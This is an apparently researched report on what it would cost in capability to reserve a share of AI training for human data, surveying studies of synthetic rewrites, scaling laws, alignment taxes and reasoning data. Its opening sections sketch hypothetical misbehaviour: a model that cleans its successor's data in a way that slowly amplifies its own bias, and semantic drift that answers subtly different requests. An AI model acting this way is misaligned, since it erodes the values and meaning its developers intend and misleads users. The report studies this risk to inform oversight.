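# The capability cost of reserving a share of AI training for human data

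## What would a reserved share of human data be, and what could it cost?

A reserved share of human data, or human floor, is a rule that requires an AI developer to take at least a fixed fraction of its training material from people. Models may supply the rest. Human data is text, code, solutions, ratings or other material that people produce without a model writing it. Synthetic data is material that a model generates, whether from nothing, from a prompt or from a human source text. The human share is the fraction of the training material that comes from people.

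Reserving a share of training for human data matters most where models help to build the next models. The older model then writes much of what the newer one learns from, so even its slight flaws can carry over to the newer one. People have argued for keeping human data in that process, but nobody seems to have formally proposed a minimum share, the unit to measure it in, or the stage of training it would apply to. A reserved share could therefore mean many different rules, with capability costs ranging from almost none to very large.

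### Where people and models supply the material

A language model starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make the correct token slightly more likely. After trillions of tokens, the model has learned grammar, facts, programming languages and a fair amount of reasoning. Early models learned mostly from web pages, public code and academic papers, according to *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026).

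*K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, says that most of the family was pretrained on 22 trillion tokens, about 10 trillion of them synthetic, so the human share was at most about 55 percent. Nearly 17 percent of the corpus is problem-solving with the reasoning written out, and the developers check little of it. They don't compare the mathematics with reference answers or run the generated code, because they argue that a solution with a wrong ending still contains thousands of tokens of valid steps. They may well be right about capability, but skipping these checks also means that a lot of unexamined model writing goes into the successor model.

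The shift is partly due to limited supply. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes a move from a shortage of computing power to a shortage of data, because the supply of good human text no longer grows as fast as computing power. Developers can get more training data from human text by having a model restate a document in another style, for example by turning a web page into a tutorial. The rewrite takes its subject matter from a person and its wording from a model, and it counts as synthetic.

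Some developers follow pretraining with midtraining, a shorter stage on richer material. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a midtraining mix of 100 billion tokens. One synthetic mathematics set makes up 10.7 percent of the mix, and two synthetic instruction sets make up another 6.1 percent.

Post-training comes next and usually begins with supervised finetuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers to requests. Either a person or another model can write the answers.

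In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task without being shown the answer, something scores the attempt, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring attempts more likely. For mathematics and code, the scorer is often a verifier, a program that checks whether the answer is right. For style and conduct, developers rely on ratings, in which a person, or a model standing in for one, picks the better of two answers. Developers can train on those choices directly, or first use them to train a separate model that scores the quality of answers. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) studied the second method in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*.

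The model writes the attempts, or rollouts, itself. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses batches of 256 problems with eight attempts at each and up to 3,072 tokens per attempt, so the model writes up to about six million tokens per batch. People can write the problems and the verifier, but if they also wrote the attempts, the stage would be imitation again.

*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Swiss public project took existing models through further pretraining, supervised finetuning, reinforcement learning with verifiers and preference training. The smaller model then went through a last stage based on a published charter of values. For the preference data, a judge model scores candidate answers against rubrics. A developer can therefore run a stage meant solely to instil human values without collecting a human rating for each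 answer.

### Why anyone would reserve a share

Quintin Pope, Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler (2023) set out the underlying worry in their research agenda, "supervising AIs improving AIs". They tentatively hold that improving AI through data is riskier than improving it through algorithms, because data shapes behaviour more directly, whereas a better architecture or optimizer is mostly neutral between values. They also judged that the models of 2023 were closer to automating data work than algorithm design, and that new algorithms were unlikely to break existing alignment methods badly.

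In one of their examples, a model with a slight bias against some group cleans up its own training set, partly by deleting texts that look factually implausible. It keeps a few too many texts hostile to that group and deletes a few too many favourable ones. The next model trained on the set is more biased and cleans the following set even more unevenly. The same loop could strengthen any mild tendency, even a preference for one style of prose.

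Their other concern is semantic drift, where a model's words stop meaning what they used to. Plain instructions work because pretraining on human text forces a model to learn how people use language. As models train increasingly on their own output, they may lose their connection to the human data that first fixed their concepts, which Pope, Dudney and Engeler call "loss of human grounding". A user who asked for secure code might then get a fluent answer to a subtly different request. The agenda suggests "maintaining a strong connection to human-generated data" as a remedy, but gives no percentage or quota. The two projects they were pursuing were both about measurement. One was to find unexpected changes in behaviour after finetuning, and the other was to test how well models can reason about influences on their own values.

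A toy model shows what a fixed share of human data might achieve. Each generation adds one unit of new bias and inherits the old bias in proportion to the synthetic share of its data. With no human data, the bias reaches twenty units after twenty generations and keeps growing. With a human share of 10 percent it levels off at ten units, and with 30 percent at a little over three. (For a share *h* the ceiling is 1/*h*.) If each generation also exaggerates the bias it inherits by a fifth, the bias grows without limit at a 10 percent share, because 1.2 × 0.9 is more than one, but stays bounded at any share above about 17 percent. In this model, a large enough share limits the bias without removing it, and a share that is too small only slows its growth.

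The arithmetic depends heavily on the assumption that human data pulls a model back in proportion to its share. The actual effect could be smaller or larger. A trillion tokens of human web text might do very little about a bias that came in later through model-written ratings, while a small amount of human data in the right place can have a large effect. Pope and his co-authors cite OpenAI's experience with InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, where mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning greatly reduced performance losses on standard language tests. They also cite work at Meta that kept almost all of a model's earlier performance by replaying just 1 percent of the old data. Both results concern skills, and values may not behave the same way. Replay also requires choosing which old data to keep, and those choices can build up a bias over time.

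### Fifty percent of what?

Suppose a regulator sets the floor at 50 percent. The number has no meaning until someone says what to count.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives figures for Olmo 3 that come to about 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 150 billion of midtraining and related work, and 45 billion of post-training. Post-training is less than one percent of the total.

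An imaginary run, somewhat larger and with simpler numbers, pretrains on 10 trillion tokens, 6 trillion of them written by people. Its imitation stage has 20 billion tokens, 1 billion of them from people. Its reinforcement learning uses 100,000 problems of about 200 tokens each, 80,000 of them written by people. The model makes eight attempts at each problem, at 5,000 tokens per attempt. The run also uses a million ratings, each comparing two model-written answers (another billion tokens in all). People give 50,000 of the ratings and a judge model gives the rest.

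| What the regulator counts | Total | From people | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the whole run | about 10 trillion | about 6 trillion | 60% |
| Problems set for reinforcement learning | 100,000 | 80,000 | 80% |
| Ratings given | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 5% |
| Tokens of problems and rollouts | about 4 billion | 16 million | 0.4% |

The same developer easily meets the floor when the human share is measured in tokens or problems, but falls short by a factor of ten when it is measured in ratings. In the table, the same 100,000 problems give a human share of 80 percent if the regulator counts problems and 0.4 percent if it counts the text around them. Even 0.4 percent overstates the human share, because reinforcement learning normally adjusts the model on its own attempts, not on the wording of the problem.

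A more serious defect of counting tokens over the whole run is that pretraining supplies nearly all of them. A developer could stop using human writers and raters in post-training, and the human share would fall by only about a hundredth of a percentage point. This matters to anyone who wants the floor because of values, since developers shape a model's behavior most deliberately in post-training.

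A token floor applied to each stage separately would have the opposite problem. No number of human-written problems could satisfy it in reinforcement learning. To reach 20 percent, the developer in the example would have to mix in about a billion tokens of ordinary human text for the model to predict alongside its rollouts. This is possible, and OpenAI did something similar with InstructGPT, but it differs from having people take part in the reinforcement learning itself.

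Measuring the share in tokens also requires deciding whether to count repeated text each time the model reads it, because developers repeat data. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists each source's raw tokens, epochs (full passes over the data) and resulting effective tokens, and computes shares from the effective count. This choice can determine whether a training run complies. One trillion human tokens and three trillion synthetic ones make a human share of 25 percent. If the model reads the human text four times and the synthetic text once, the human share of effective tokens is 57 percent, without any new human text.

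The human share of a corpus also depends on whether it is counted by tokens or by source documents. *It's All Training* (2026) presents SYNTH, a wholly synthetic training corpus, and reports that 50,000 Wikipedia articles are enough to build a workable pretraining environment. The human share of such a corpus is zero by tokens but could be 100 percent by source documents, so developers would have strong reason to dispute which measure a floor uses.

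### The alignment tax

A floor costs nothing if the developer would have met it anyway. K2-Horizon's smaller models, trained on about 45 percent synthetic tokens, might already meet a floor of 50 percent human tokens. A floor has a cost when it makes a developer give up synthetic data it would have preferred, or pay people for material a model could have written.

Researchers call a loss of this kind an alignment tax, meaning the capability, money or time that a developer gives up to make a system safer than the cheapest equally capable alternative. The term goes back at least to *AI alignment landscape*, a 2019 talk that Paul Christiano posted online. Under the post, Rohin Shah defined the term as "extra technical cost for safety". *Alignment tax*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, records Christiano's two ways of dealing with the tax. One is to get developers to accept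 it, through persuasion or agreements between them. The other is to reduce it through research. A mandatory minimum share of human data is an attempt at the first approach, but its prospects depend a good deal on whether research can reduce the tax.

Askell and colleagues used "tax" more narrowly, to mean performance that a model loses. They gave their language models a prompt of fourteen example conversations, in which the assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate, and measured how it affected other abilities. Small models got worse at writing Python, but the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, got better, so the tax on that test was negative. On Lambada, a word-prediction test, models of every size did slightly worse. They added that heavier interventions might still reduce performance, and a rule about what goes into the training data is a far heavier intervention than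 a prompt.

Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* separates three burdens of aligning a model that people tend to conflate. A performance tax is lost ability compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and expense of alignment, including researchers' time, computing and payments to human raters. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT was 5 to 20 percent of the development cost of GPT-3, the model it was built from. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay alignment adds before release. Post-training took about nine months for GPT-3, but by the time of writing Leike thought three months would be enough to produce a pretty good model.

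A human floor could impose any of these, and a developer has some choice about which. It can train on less synthetic data and accept a weaker model, or it can hire mathematicians and programmers to write what a model would have written, which takes money and probably months. Reports of a "small" tax therefore need checking, because a benchmark score may hold steady only because the developer spent more money or time.

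Researchers who study pretraining often measure performance in bits per byte (BPB), which shows how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Lower is better. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of 1 in 32, the penalty is five bits, because 32 is two to the fifth power. If that token is five bytes long (about five letters), the penalty is 1 BPB. If the model had given the token a probability of 1 in 2, the penalty would have been one bit, or 0.2 BPB. Averaged over many documents, the differences between good models are much smaller than this.

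BPB is hard to relate to a budget, so it helps to convert it into a compute multiplier, which is how many times more computing power a constrained developer needs to match an unconstrained one. If a developer without a floor reaches 0.90 BPB with $100 million of computing, and a developer with one needs $150 million to reach the same score, the multiplier is 1.5. Tiny gaps in BPB can go with large gaps in computing. Roberts and colleagues fitted a law for how prediction improves as rewrites replace part of the human text. In their experiments, one model scored 0.983 BPB, and the model that had written its rewrites scored 0.972 after about eleven times as much training computation. The two models differ in size and training data, so the factor of eleven does not measure the effect of a human floor, but it is a reason not to treat a difference in the second decimal place as negligible.

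Leike proposed a similar conversion for the finished model in use. If the safer model must always produce two answers and keep the better one to match its rival, the tax is 100 percent, which is a multiplier of 2. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks, the multiplier is 0.9 + 0.4, or 1.3. (Leike put this case at 40 percent, which leaves out that the model would have made one of the four attempts anyway.)

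Performance taxes could also compound from one generation to the next when AI systems do the alignment work on their successors, as Leike warned. A multiplier of 1.1 that carried over in full would reach about 1.6 after five generations. It need not carry over, since each new model can start afresh from the same human text. The tax compounds only to the extent that a slightly weaker model is also worse at building the next one.

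## How much human text can be replaced in pretraining before models get worse?

For general English text, the best pretraining mixtures that researchers have found are about one third synthetic, so reserving up to two thirds of the data for human text need not make models worse. For question answering, mathematics and code, the best synthetic share seems to be much higher. These figures come from models much smaller than today's best, or trained on much less text, and the studies' results partly conflict on whether the best synthetic share rises or falls as training grows.

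### A law for rewrites

The most detailed study is the one that Roberts and colleagues published in October 2026. They wanted to know what fraction of a training corpus should consist of rewrites, and they answered with a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss (here, its BPB score) from its size and its training data. The law is

L = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E(R) + F(R, D, T)

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of tokens the model reads, *R* the fraction of those tokens that are rewrites, and *T* the number of different human tokens available. The other letters are constants or functions that the researchers fitted to hundreds of training runs.

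The term A/Nᵅ is the loss from the model's limited size, and B/Dᵝ is the loss from its limited training data. Both terms shrink more slowly as the model and dataset grow. In the fit for general text, doubling the parameters removes about 13 percent of the size term, and doubling the tokens removes about 15 percent of the data term.

E(R) is what would remain for an infinitely large model with unlimited data. Such a model would reproduce its training mixture perfectly, so its remaining loss would come from the unpredictability of language itself and from any difference between the training mixture and the test text. Roberts and colleagues approximate that difference by dividing the test text into a part that human documents cover better and a part that rewrites cover better:

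E(R) = E₀ − λₙ log(1 − (1 − ρₙ)R) − λₛ log(ρₛ + (1 − ρₛ)R)

Here λₙ is the weight of the part that favours human text, and λₛ is the weight of the part that favours rewrites. The two ρ values measure how well each source covers the other's part, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (equally well).

Most of the later results follow from the logarithms. Going from 1 to 2 percent rewrites roughly doubles the probability the model gives to the kind of text that rewrites cover. Going from 2 to 4 percent doubles it again, so each equal gain replaces twice as much human text as the last. Cutting the human share from 20 to 10 percent does nearly as much damage as cutting it from 100 to 50. The first rewrites added and the last human documents removed therefore matter most. If neither source covered the other's part at all, the best rewrite fraction would be the rewrites' share of the weight, λₛ/(λₙ + λₛ), which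 is 32 percent for general text.

*R* does not appear in the size and data terms, so the law assumes that rewrites change the loss a model approaches but not how fast loss falls as size and data grow. A statistical test rejected this assumption as an exact description. The optimal number of training tokens was about 20 percent higher at a rewrite fraction of 80 percent than with human text alone. But ignoring this shift raised loss by at most 0.0015 BPB, so the assumption seems good enough over the tested range.

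F is a penalty for reading the same human text repeatedly:

F = P(1 − R)ˢ((1 − R)D/T − 1)

The fraction (1 − R)D/T is the number of epochs over the human text, and the penalty is zero up to one epoch. Suppose a developer has 5 billion human tokens and trains a model on 20 billion tokens. Without rewrites, the model trains on the human text for four epochs, and the penalty is 3P. If half the training tokens are rewrites, it trains on the human text for only two epochs. That leaves one excess epoch instead of three, and the factor (1 − R)ˢ shrinks the penalty further. With the value of *s* fitted to the 3-billion-parameter models, the penalty falls by more than 90%.

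Rewriting also takes computing power, which the researchers deduct from the training budget. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Rewriting takes about four operations per parameter of the rewriter for each new token, two to read the source and two to write the result. With a rewriter of Nᵣ parameters, the total is 6ND + 4NᵣRD, which leaves out the computation used to train the rewriter. The rewriter, an open model called SmolLM2, has 1.7 billion parameters. Writing a token therefore takes twice as much computation as training on it when the new model has 550 million parameters, but only about a twentieth as much when it has 22 billion. This makes rewrites more worthwhile as models grow, even if they teach exactly as much as before.

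### The best fraction depends on the test

To fit the law, Roberts and colleagues trained models at eleven rewrite fractions, from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten, on budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 9 × 10¹⁹ operations. Their human text came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and they removed everything dated 2023 or later to keep out model-written text. They used SmolLM2 to rewrite each page as a mathematical exposition, a list of frequently asked questions, a table or a tutorial. They then tested all eleven fractions at 10²¹ operations and a handful at 10²², where the main test run trained a 22-billion-parameter model on 76 billion tokens. A version of the law fitted only to budgets up to 3 × 10²⁰ predicted that run's loss to within 1.1 percent.

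For general text, the estimated best fraction rose from under 10 percent at the smallest compute budget to 32 percent at 10²² operations, where 32 percent also scored best among the fractions tested. Under the fitted law, more compute would hardly raise it. For question answering, the estimated best fraction levels off at 77 percent. For mathematics and code, it reaches 100 percent within the range of budgets used for the fit.

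The figure for general text is an average over 16 sources that differ widely. The best fraction of rewrites stayed at zero throughout the fitted range for Wikipedia and two large web collections, but approaches 89 percent for a collection of programming languages. Question answering varies too. The best fraction is more than 80 percent for science exams and a test of 57 academic subjects, but less than 10 percent for HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene. The result also depends on the scoring method. At 10²² operations, the best fraction for question answering is about 75 percent by BPB and 64 percent by the number of correct answers. The 32 percent figure therefore partly reflects the composition of one benchmark, and regulators can't treat it as a general law.

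The 100 percent for mathematics and code needs more caution. SmolLM2 was trained on specialised collections of mathematics and code, which FineWeb-Edu largely lacks, so its rewrites probably passed on knowledge from human material that was missing from the human side of the comparison. The result shows that models learn code better from rewrites than from educational web pages, but it gives little indication of whether rewrites would beat good human code. The forecasts were also much less accurate here, as models trained at the predicted best settings had losses 14 percent above the forecast in mathematics and 32 percent above it in code.

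The scale is a further limit. K2-Horizon's pretraining corpus has nearly 300 times as many tokens as the 22-billion-parameter model read.

### Rephrased text and textbooks

A year earlier, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) had reached a similar figure for general text with a different method in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. The researchers, mainly at Meta, trained more than a thousand models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They used a 7-billion-parameter model to produce three kinds of synthetic text: web pages rephrased in clear, encyclopedia-like English, web pages recast as questions and answers, and new textbook chapters written from keywords. They measured loss on English text outside mathematics and code.

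At the larger data budgets, a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached a given loss five to ten times faster than web text alone. Training only on rephrased text was no faster than training only on web text, and training only on textbooks was clearly worse. A mixture with one third textbooks overtook web text alone after about 20 billion tokens, but one with two thirds textbooks never did.

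A floor of 65 percent human text would preserve the whole speed-up of five to ten times, because the mixture that achieves it is two-thirds human. A developer that refused all synthetic data would lose the speed-up, which would be a very large loss. However, the speed-up is measured against unfiltered web pages, which are a weak baseline. Serious developers filter their human text heavily, and good filtering leaves less for rewriting to improve. When Roberts and colleagues repeated part of their work on a stronger human corpus, the best synthetic fraction dropped to about 8 percent.

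Kang and colleagues then trained about 400 more models to refine their estimate, and concluded that the best share of rephrased text settles near 30 percent. This estimate is loose, because they list no shares between 20 and 50 percent for this search, and their main runs add only 33 percent in that range. Its agreement with the 32 percent found by Roberts and colleagues is encouraging, but the two studies used different human text, rewriters and tests, and some of the agreement may be luck.

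They also looked for signs of model collapse, the decline predicted when models train on other models' output. Rephrased text did not cause this decline, but generated textbooks produced roughly the pattern the theory predicts. The experiments cover only one round, in which human text and one existing model are used to produce one new model. The case for a minimum share of human text depends on what happens over many rounds, and the best mixture for one round might not be the best for ten.

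A stronger rewriter does not necessarily help. Kang and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter rewriter beat one with 3 billion, but a 70-billion-parameter rewriter was no better than the 8-billion one, and was worse for encyclopedia-style text. Roberts and colleagues report that *BeyondWeb* (2025), a study by Pratyush Maini and colleagues at the data company DatologyAI, found that larger rewriters stop helping at around 3 billion parameters. They also report that, in the same study, rewrites still helped in training runs of a trillion tokens, and models that did better on benchmarks did not reliably produce more useful rewrites. If that holds generally, developers can produce synthetic text cheaply, and its price will do little to stop them from replacing human text.

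### When human text runs out

The experiments described so far assume that the developer has as much fresh human text as it can use. Frontier developers increasingly do not, and Roberts and colleagues ran a second set of experiments for that case. They limited the human text to 5 billion tokens and trained models of 550 million to 3 billion parameters on budgets equal to 3 to 24 passes over it. Each model's rewriter was the same size as the model and had learned from the same 5 billion tokens, plus 4,000 example rewrites from a stronger model to teach it the task. The rewriter could therefore pass on very little outside knowledge.

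For models with 3 billion parameters, the best of the six fractions of rewrites tested was 13 percent at the smallest budget and 71 percent at the largest. The fitted law gives a lower optimum for the largest budget, about 57 percent.

The share of rewrites rose from 13 percent at the small budget to 71 percent at the large one, even though the amount of human text, counting repeats, also grew. At the small budget, the best run made about 2.4 passes over the human stock and added about 2 billion tokens of rewrites. At the large budget, it made about 4.7 passes and added about 58 billion. A 50 percent floor on human text would have forced the developer to drop useful rewrites at the large budget or repeat human text past the point where repetition helps.

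Models trained only on the human stock began to deteriorate after only about three passes. After 24 passes, the 3-billion-parameter model had worsened to 1.512 BPB, against about 1.16 for the best mixture. Stopping earlier would have given the human-only model its best score of 1.241, which is better than the 1.264 that the model trained on rewrites alone finished with. Question answering took longer to deteriorate than the general average, and human text alone was still best at six passes.

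Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, also let a model supply its own extra data, but gave it more freedom. Their method finds pairs of related documents in the human corpus, trains the model to write the second from the first, and then has it write new companions to documents throughout the corpus. In one human-written forum post about San Diego coffee houses, the writer complained of average baristas at Café Lestat. In a synthetic companion to that post, Café Lestat is the best in town and its baristas are amazing. Such text keeps the topic of its source but not necessarily the meaning, which is close to the semantic drift that worries proponents of human grounding.

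Their 3-billion-parameter model nevertheless improved. With 10 billion human tokens and a training run of 200 billion, the best of the five synthetic shares they tested was 37.5 percent. That mix achieved 42 percent of the gain in question answering that twenty times as much human text would have brought. With 50 billion human tokens and a run of one trillion, the best share was 12.5 percent, though the only alternatives they tried were zero and 25 percent. The synthetic text was a useful addition to its sources even though it was less accurate. An automated check found factual errors in 15 percent of the synthetic documents from the smaller experiment and 9 percent from the larger, compared with 2 percent of the human ones.

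### Why mixtures win

Vocabulary coverage partly explains the results. Kang and colleagues counted words in their training and test collections and found that every training collection lacked some words that were common in the tests, which raised the loss. Synthetic text had a slightly narrower vocabulary than web text. But web text matched the tests most closely and still did not train the best models, so similarity to the tests cannot fully explain the results.

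Variety of format also seems to matter. About 84 percent of the lines in the human pages that Roberts and colleagues used were prose, whereas the rewrites had many more lists, tables and headings. Removing any one of these four formats from the rewrites made the models worse, and removing prose hurt most. Human documents supply the facts and the ordinary prose, and rewrites present the same facts in formats that human authors rarely use.

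Yang and colleagues argue that real documents are worth repeating more often than synthetic ones because they are better, but that each repeat helps the model less, until a mediocre new document is worth more than repeating a good one again. Larger training budgets require more repetition, so they strengthen this reason for replacing some human text.

Another possibility is that rewrites work mainly by passing on what the rewriter knows. Yang and colleagues hold that most synthetic data works this way, so its benefit runs out once the new model catches up with its teacher. The main test run of Roberts and colleagues is some evidence against such a ceiling. After about a tenth of the training computation, its model predicted 10 of the 16 general-text sources better than the rewriter did, though it remained worse on the other six, including code. Both studies also found gains when the model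 itself or an equally capable one wrote the synthetic text. Outside knowledge probably explains much of the advantage in mathematics and code, but it cannot explain all of it in general text.

### Does the best share rise or fall with size?

| Study and kind of synthetic text | What grows | Best synthetic share |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts and colleagues, rewrites, ample human text | Computing, and model size with it | Under 10%, rising to 32% |
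| Roberts and colleagues, rewrites, 5 billion human tokens | Computing, at 3 billion parameters | 13%, rising to 71% |
| Kang and colleagues, encyclopedia style | Model and data | About 30% throughout |
| Kang and colleagues, questions and answers | Model and data | About 50%, falling towards 30% |
| Kang and colleagues, textbooks | Model and data | Under 5%, rising, but mostly below the rephrased shares |
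| Yang and colleagues, companion documents | Data, at 3 billion parameters | 37.5%, falling to 12.5% |

These results conflict less than they seem to. When human text was ample, the best share of rewritten text that Roberts and colleagues found rose because rewriting came to need little compute relative to training. If rewriting needed no compute, their law would put the best share at about 33 percent at every model size. Kang and colleagues, who didn't count the compute for rewriting, found about 30 percent. When human text was scarce, the best share rose at a fixed model size because the human text was repeated.

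Model size cannot explain the fall that Yang and colleagues found either, since both of their experiments used 3 billion parameters. Their larger experiment had five times as much human text, and its scores on most benchmarks had nearly stopped improving, which may have left less for synthetic text to add. It is hard to conclude more from only two synthetic settings.

Some evidence still suggests that model size itself matters. When Kang and colleagues extrapolated their trends to larger models, a mixture with two thirds rephrased text was projected to do slightly worse than one with a third, while extrapolating to more data slightly favoured the two-thirds mixture. But their largest model had 3 billion parameters, and they extended the trends to 400 billion. In another 2026 study, Tian Qin and colleagues projected from models of at most 600 million parameters that paraphrases would stop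 helping beyond 7 billion. Roberts and colleagues' 22-billion-parameter model clearly beat a model of the same size trained on human text alone, which contradicts that projection.

For a frontier developer, then, size itself may matter less than three other factors. Cheap rewriting and scarce human text raise the best synthetic share, and well-filtered human text lowers it. The first two factors will probably grow stronger as computing power outpaces the supply of human writing, so a fixed minimum share of human data that does not reduce capability today could reduce it substantially later.

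### No human text at all

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev et al., 2026) reduces the human share to zero. Two models start with random parameters. One, the generator, writes short programs in a minimal programming language that can in principle express any computation. The other, the learner, trains to predict the bytes these programs output. The generator earns a reward for programs whose output moves the learner further in directions in which it has already been making progress. This discourages both trivial sequences and random noise, since neither helps the learner keep improving.

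The learner never trains on human text, although the researchers used a sample of web text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate. Its predictions of English, computer code, images, speech and melodies all improved steadily with more computing. It also learned to perform tasks, such as reversing a string, after seeing a few examples. Random programs from the same language produced much slower progress, so the generator's choices mattered. But on text and code, training on sequences from simple hand-designed grammars worked better than self-play.

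All the models had fewer than 25 million parameters, and the main test model of Roberts and colleagues is nearly 900 times larger. Cowsik and colleagues say that self-play can teach general patterns such as copying, counting and nesting, but not facts about a particular world, such as the capital of France or the meaning of an English word. A larger model would still face this limit. They present self-play as a possible complement to natural data, not a replacement. Self-play also complicates a human floor, because its data is entirely synthetic but was not written by an earlier model trained on human text, so it has no predecessor's values to pass on.

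### What open models disclose

The few synthetic shares that developers publish are broadly in line with these experiments. K2-Horizon's smaller models were trained on about 45 percent synthetic tokens. This is above the best share for general text and below the much higher ones for question answering, mathematics and code, as expected for models meant to do all of these. If all the worked problem-solving in that corpus is synthetic, about a third of the rest is too, which is close to the 30 to 32 percent from the experiments. This may be a coincidence, because the rest is not all general text.

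Other open projects also show that a single figure can mislead. The synthetic sets in Olmo 3's midtraining mix look substantial, but midtraining accounts for less than 2 percent of the model's training tokens. Microsoft's Phi models relied heavily on textbook-style data in pretraining. Kang and colleagues report that Phi-4's developers credit this data with better reasoning, especially in long training runs where more web text adds little. The developers also acknowledge weaker factual grounding and a greater risk of invented facts.

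## How far does model-generated data beat human data in mathematics, code and reasoning?

Model-generated solutions to mathematics problems can train far better models than human-written solutions do. For code, the two kinds of data are about equally effective. Human-written problems still train slightly better models than model-generated problems in most direct comparisons, and a combination does best. Requiring a minimum share of human data could therefore reduce capability in these subjects a great deal if the requirement covers solutions, but hardly at all if it covers problems.

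The pretraining experiments did not answer this question. Rewrites did best in mathematics and code, but the experiments compared them with educational web pages, which contain little good mathematics or code. Post-training allows a fairer comparison because researchers can give people and models the same problems.

### The same fifty problems

*The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (Du, Kisačanin and colleagues, 2025) offers the closest comparison. The researchers took 50 problems from an online forum for competition mathematics. Most were between the AIME, an American contest for strong school students, and the national olympiad in difficulty. Volunteers who had competed in such contests solved the problems and wrote out their thinking in detail. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model (one that writes long exploratory working before it answers), solved the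 same problems. The researchers then trained the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, to imitate either the volunteers or the reasoning model.

They tested each resulting model on 256 recent contest problems, with 64 attempts at each.

| Solutions used for training | Number | Average accuracy | Accuracy of the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, four successive versions | 50 each | 3.9 to 5.5% | 10.9 to 15.2% |
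| Last human version, edited by a model | 50 | 7.8 to 10.0% | 15.6 to 18.0% |
| Ordinary model | 2,499 or 4,953 | 11.5 to 12.3% | 14.5 to 14.8% |
| Reasoning model | 50 | 19.3% | 33.6% |

Training on the human solutions achieved almost nothing. The base model scored 5.4 percent without any training when its prompt included 20 of the reasoning model's solutions. Training on 50 of the reasoning model's solutions raised its score well above the 11.7 percent of a specialised mathematics model with 72 billion parameters, which does not reason at length.

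The table also shows that it isn't enough for a model to have written the solutions. The ordinary model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, wrote thousands of correct solutions following instructions to think aloud, doubt itself and try alternatives. Training on them brought the base model only to about the level of the 72-billion-parameter model. A second round, with more self-checking edited in by the ordinary model, made no real difference.

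### Why the reasoning model taught more

Du and colleagues suggest that the reasoning model shows its search for a solution, while people usually write up a solution they have already found. The model may find that two angles of a triangle are equal, then a second pair, and only then conclude that the triangle is equilateral. A person often states the conclusion first and then justifies it. A model that imitates such text learns to state conclusions it has no way to reach.

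This is plausible, but the study's own results support it only weakly. The volunteers revised their solutions three times. They first added headings such as "But wait..." where an approach failed, then a section on easy special cases, and finally put the steps in the order someone might discover them. The last revision addressed the fault the researchers had identified, yet accuracy was 4.5 percent, compared with 5.5 percent for the first version. People may be unable to reconstruct a search convincingly once they know how it ends, or something else may matter more.

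Further tests ruled out several explanations for the gap. Training on 50 of the reasoning model's solutions with wrong final answers worked as well as training on correct ones, giving 21.2 percent accuracy. Deleting the model's ten most frequent phrases like "but wait" left accuracy at 18.7 percent. Ten problems with five solutions each worked as well as 50 problems with one each. Length can't explain the gap either, because a set of the model's solutions averaging about 2,400 tokens still gave 19.7 percent, and the human solutions were longer than that. Du and colleagues conclude that the underlying structure of the reasoning is responsible, which seems right but leaves that structure largely undefined.

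Consistency may partly explain why the model-written solutions worked better. Several volunteers wrote the human solutions, each in their own way, whereas one model wrote all the others. Fifty examples are very few for learning a method when their styles vary. When a model edited the last version of the human solutions, which made them more uniform, accuracy rose from 4.5 percent to as much as 10.0 percent.

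Familiarity may also explain part of the gap, though the study did not test for it. The reasoning model and the base model both belong to the Qwen family, so the base model may have learned the reasoning model's way of writing more easily than the volunteers'. A base model from another family might show a smaller gap. The comparison also covers only 50 problems and unpaid solvers, and the researchers picked each model solution from 512 attempts, an advantage the volunteers did not have. Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters did not beat the 72-billion-parameter model even when trained on the reasoning model's solutions. Du and colleagues remain hopeful that small numbers of carefully prepared human solutions could work.

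An earlier study gives some reason for that hope. Simonds and Lau (2024), in *REL*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on 100 worked solutions to old AIME problems. Its accuracy on the 2024 contest rose from 6.7 to 18.9 percent. The size of the gain is uncertain because the test had only 30 questions, each run three times, and the number of correct answers rose from 6 to 17 out of 90. Training on up to 1,000 of the contest's standard solutions, which go straight to the answer, did not improve accuracy.

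People and models produced these "human" solutions together. A person talked through each problem aloud, software transcribed the speech, and models expanded the transcript with more brainstorming and checking. A person then edited the result. A strict definition of human data would exclude the finished text. Simonds and Lau say that skilled people could have written the solutions themselves, but less efficiently. They also found that leaving people's algebra slips in the data caused the trained models to make mistakes in calculations they had previously got right.

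The human examples still mattered, because models prompted to reflect and backtrack without them produced only superficial imitations of this behaviour. Simonds and Lau then had the larger GPT-4o generate more worked solutions and trained it on them over several rounds, which raised its score from 22.2 to 27.8 percent. The solutions became more thorough, but the model used strategies such as solving a simpler version of the problem first only if a person had demonstrated them. In some solutions the model also corrected itself in circles, an early sign of collapse.

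Simonds and Lau agree with Du and colleagues that finished solutions are poor teaching material for difficult mathematics, but they disagree about whether people can supply better material. REL doesn't show that people can supply it alone, because models helped write the successful examples.

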